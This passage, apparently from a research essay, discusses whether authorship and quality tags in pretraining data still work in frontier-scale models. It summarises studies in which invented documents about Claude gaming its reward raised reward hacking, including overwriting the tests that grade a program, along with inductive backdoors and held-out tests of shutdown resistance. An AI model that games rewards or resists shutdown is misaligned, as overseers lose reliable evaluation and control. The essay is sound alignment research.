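Increasing network size also didn't help with every gap in the data. The networks did worse when some modules occurred only rarely, and when one group of modules never occurred together with the rest. The first failure suggests that models may also do worse with the tag value "beyond any human", which will be rare in any corpus for some time. The second is the broken chain of cells from the additivity theorem.

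Results for language models are more mixed. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often a model fails a problem although it can solve every step separately. The failure rate fell from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter one, but did not improve between 70 and 405 billion. Reasoning models of the time did not always eliminate these failures either. Current models may do better, and chaining two steps is a different skill from writing text that fits two tags. Success on one pair of attributes may also be weak evidence of success on another. In image tests, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that almost no type of model could handle new combinations of shape and size in any dataset that had both, while other pairs were much easier.

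A larger model will probably follow the tags "human, high" better, if only because small models can be poor at using two headers at all. Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with web addresses and quality scores, and it did not seem to use either one consistently.

Redhardt and colleagues also offer a check that works at any model size. A linear decoder could read the modules from the hidden activations of networks that handled new combinations. In networks that failed, the deeper layers lost this information, even when the input stated it explicitly. Without a full-grid run, an experimenter could give a model the header "human, high" and test whether "human" is still readable in the later layers. If it isn't, the model has probably dropped the author tag.

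### More tagged documents

A frontier corpus would have far more documents under each tag, but researchers dispute whether that helps with missing combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on grids of two attributes, such as colour and shape. Performance on the missing combinations improved when they added new attribute values and new combinations, but not when they added more images of combinations already in training. They picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on the test combinations, which favoured the models.

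*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that the amount of data does matter, since accuracy on unseen combinations rose in every task as the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 images. These models are more like language models because they generate images instead of classifying them, but with so few images they may still have been learning the individual attributes. In both studies, models did better when they had seen more of the combinations. Adding documents with the superhuman grade can't provide that variety, because each new one would still have an AI author.

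Large corpora also have gaps in their labels. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, an image model got 98.4% of new combinations right when given exact attribute labels, 65.6% with captions in ordinary language, and 47.3% with captions that left out some attributes. On the harder new combinations, accuracy with the partial captions was only 1.6%. English descriptions worked well for Redhardt and colleagues, but theirs always named every module, so missing information seems to do more damage than ordinary language. A developer who tags trillions of tokens will not know the author of many pages, and this could make the model follow its tags less reliably on every unseen pair.

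Larger corpora also contain more labelling errors. Suppose 1 in 1,000 texts tagged "human" is by an AI. The withheld run has about 24 million human-tagged documents, so about 24,000 of them are mislabelled. A corpus with 12 billion human-tagged documents would have 12 million mislabelled ones. The larger corpus would give a model many more examples from which to learn where the human tag tends to be wrong, and a larger model is better able to learn this.

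### What a large predictor can infer about the author

A small model may combine tags because it can't do anything more sophisticated. It has learned that some features of text go with "human" and others with "high", and it writes something that has both. A large predictor can treat the header as evidence and estimate what kind of author would have written the document. This is the calculation from the previous section, in which the probability of an AI author rose from 1% for good work to 91% for superhuman work.

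For "human, high", the two methods give nearly the same answer, and a large model's knowledge of human essayists helps. For "human, beyond any human", that same knowledge suggests an AI author. Obedience could therefore rise with model size on the withheld cell but fall on the superhuman one. An experimenter who saw recovery rise with size on the withheld cell might then wrongly expect the same trend on the superhuman one.

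There is some evidence that larger models rely more on what they have read about an author. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents which stated that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, often games its reward, but gave no examples of it doing so. Afterwards, the models' private reasoning mentioned pursuing reward more often, and the increase was greater in larger models. In the XL model, such mentions rose from 0.5% to 7.3% of responses. Documents that stated the opposite also raised the rate, to 2.2%, so some of the effect comes from simply reading about the topic. Reward hacking itself was less clearly related to size. It rose from 4.7% to 9.1% in the XL model but did not rise in the L model.

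In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described a related effect, which they call an inductive backdoor. When given a condition that the training examples had not covered, their fine-tuned models filled in the behaviour from background knowledge. A large predictor might treat an unseen header the same way. Whether it then appears to follow the header depends on what the background knowledge implies about that header.

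Redhardt and colleagues gave their networks descriptions that always specified the task completely, so this problem did not arise. They list ambiguous descriptions among their open questions. An authorship tag is ambiguous in this sense, since an AI may still have written a document tagged "human".

Hubinger and colleagues suggest testing what a model does when a prompt conflicts with its knowledge. The experimenter takes a passage from an electromagnetism textbook and changes the number of spatial dimensions to seven. The model could continue with science fiction, reproduce the original textbook as if the change were a typing error, or work out the correct physics for seven dimensions. The experimenter can check the continuation against the correct physics. The test requires no new pretraining, so a developer could run it on its largest model. A model that treats the seven as an error might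 well also treat "human" as an error in a superhuman header.

An experimenter could also keep the tags the same and vary the background knowledge in the training data. At each model size, one withheld run would include invented news articles reporting that magazines often print AI essays under human names, and another would include invented articles reporting that magazines check their authors carefully. If the two models write differently under "human, high", they are using background knowledge to interpret the tag. If the difference grows with model size, results from small models are a poor guide to how frontier predictors will behave.

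### Training after pretraining

Most people use models that were further trained as assistants, and that training probably weakens the effect of a human tag. Developers usually train these models to describe themselves as AIs. Given the header "human, high", such a model may write what an AI assistant would write when asked to imitate a talented person.

Tags can keep their effect through some training without them, as they did in the MeCo models, whose last tenth of pretraining had no headers. But during that stage the models were still learning to predict ordinary documents. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out that earlier analyses of composition don't directly address what post-training does to it.

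*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that pretraining can have lasting effects on an author's behaviour. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and longer text. They trained one model on ordinary data and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained two more on ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

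The test questions described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but had no counterpart to the second set. These are the shares of misaligned choices when the prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant:

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
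| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 34% of cases, and the model trained on documents about aligned AI did so in 9%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, though part of that may be due to the different prompt.

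Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect weak preferences more than a settled inclination to misbehave. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and each run used about 20,000 H100 hours. Their assistant training did not include the reinforcement learning that frontier developers now use.

The result suggests that text about a type of author changes what a model writes when it takes that author's role, and that the change can outlast assistant training. If the human tag fails and a request for superhuman work leads the model to predict an AI author, a corpus with many accounts of well-behaved AI systems may make that author less dangerous. The experiment had no authorship tags or unseen combinations, so it doesn't show that the "human" tag would keep a model from predicting an AI.

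It also gives a reason not to trust a measurement made before assistant training. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI was the worst of the four at first, but after assistant training it chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Assistant training reversed the order of these two models on this test, so it could also reverse the order of their recovery scores.

Hu and colleagues found that effects faded more than Tice and colleagues did. After realistic assistant training, the increases in the worst behaviours, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program, disappeared almost entirely, and the remaining effects were much weaker. Hu and colleagues added their documents to finished pretrained models, while Tice and colleagues mostly mixed theirs in from the start. This may not explain the difference, because Tice and colleagues got similar results with both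 timings. After assistant training, their models made misaligned choices 15% of the time when the documents were added at the very end and 13% when they were mixed in from the start.

A faded effect can also return. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues gave models assistant training, after which the models reasoned very little about reward. They then trained the models in an environment that rewarded cheating, and those that had read about Claude gaming its reward reasoned about reward much more than the others. A tag that seems to work after assistant training could also stop working after further training, so a developer would have to repeat the test after each round.

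### If the underlying bias runs the other way

Hubinger and colleagues raise a more general doubt about tests like these. They discuss questions that probe whether a model acts like an agent with its own goals, such as whether it would resist being shut down. A developer can train a model to answer these questions correctly and withhold some from training to see whether the good answers carry over. They think this may be acceptable, but they doubt that even a model that gets every held-out question right will continue to do so "if the underlying bias is against getting them right".

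A frontier predictor might be biased towards attributing superb text to AI systems. Training on many tag combinations could hide this bias well enough for the model to pass a test on a similar, withheld combination, but the bias could return when a request is more extreme or after further training.

The reply is that nobody trains the withheld run to pass. It is trained only to predict the documents in the corpus, none of which has the withheld pair of tags, so its response to that pair is evidence of the bias's direction. This reply is good if the experimenter tries only one method. If they test ten header formats and keep the one with the best recovery, they have selected for passing, and the doubt applies again. They should choose the format using some cells and test it once on a cell they haven't looked at.

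The reply also covers only the cell tested, so a predictor that passes could still be biased towards an AI author for superhuman work.

Doubt about whether small-model results carry over to frontier predictors is a reason to include tags from the start of pretraining. Tice and colleagues cite work finding that, under further training, models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. This tendency could weaken the effect of a tag added during fine-tuning, while a tag present throughout pretraining would help shape what the model reverts to.

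### What developers have disclosed

Developers of large models have used control tokens for years but have published little about them. Google's PaLM 2 (2023) had control tokens for toxicity. *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open training corpus and reviews what other developers disclosed about theirs, notes that Google used a classifier called Perspective API to find toxic text. Google did not give the threshold or the length of text it scored, and explained too little about the tokens for anyone to reproduce the method.

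*Step 3.5 Flash* gives the clearest recent account of training with headers. The model has 196 billion parameters in total, so headers are practical well above the sizes in most of the research. The developers added them to make training more efficient, and none of the fields they name records author, date or quality. Six scorers sorted the web pages into quality tiers, but the developers describe using the tiers to decide which pages to keep and how often to sample them.

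OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have disclosed whether they tag the pretraining text of their current models. If any of them do, outsiders would need to know whether AI-written text has its own label, how often that label is wrong, whether the header counts toward the loss, and whether the tags still work after assistant training.

A developer that already trains with headers could run a first test without another pretraining run. Even in a corpus of trillions of tokens, some combinations of language, domain and source will be missing, though such documents exist elsewhere. The developer could find these gaps in its own records, as Wiedemer and colleagues did for CLIP, then collect the missing documents and measure how well the trained model predicts them under headers absent from its training data.
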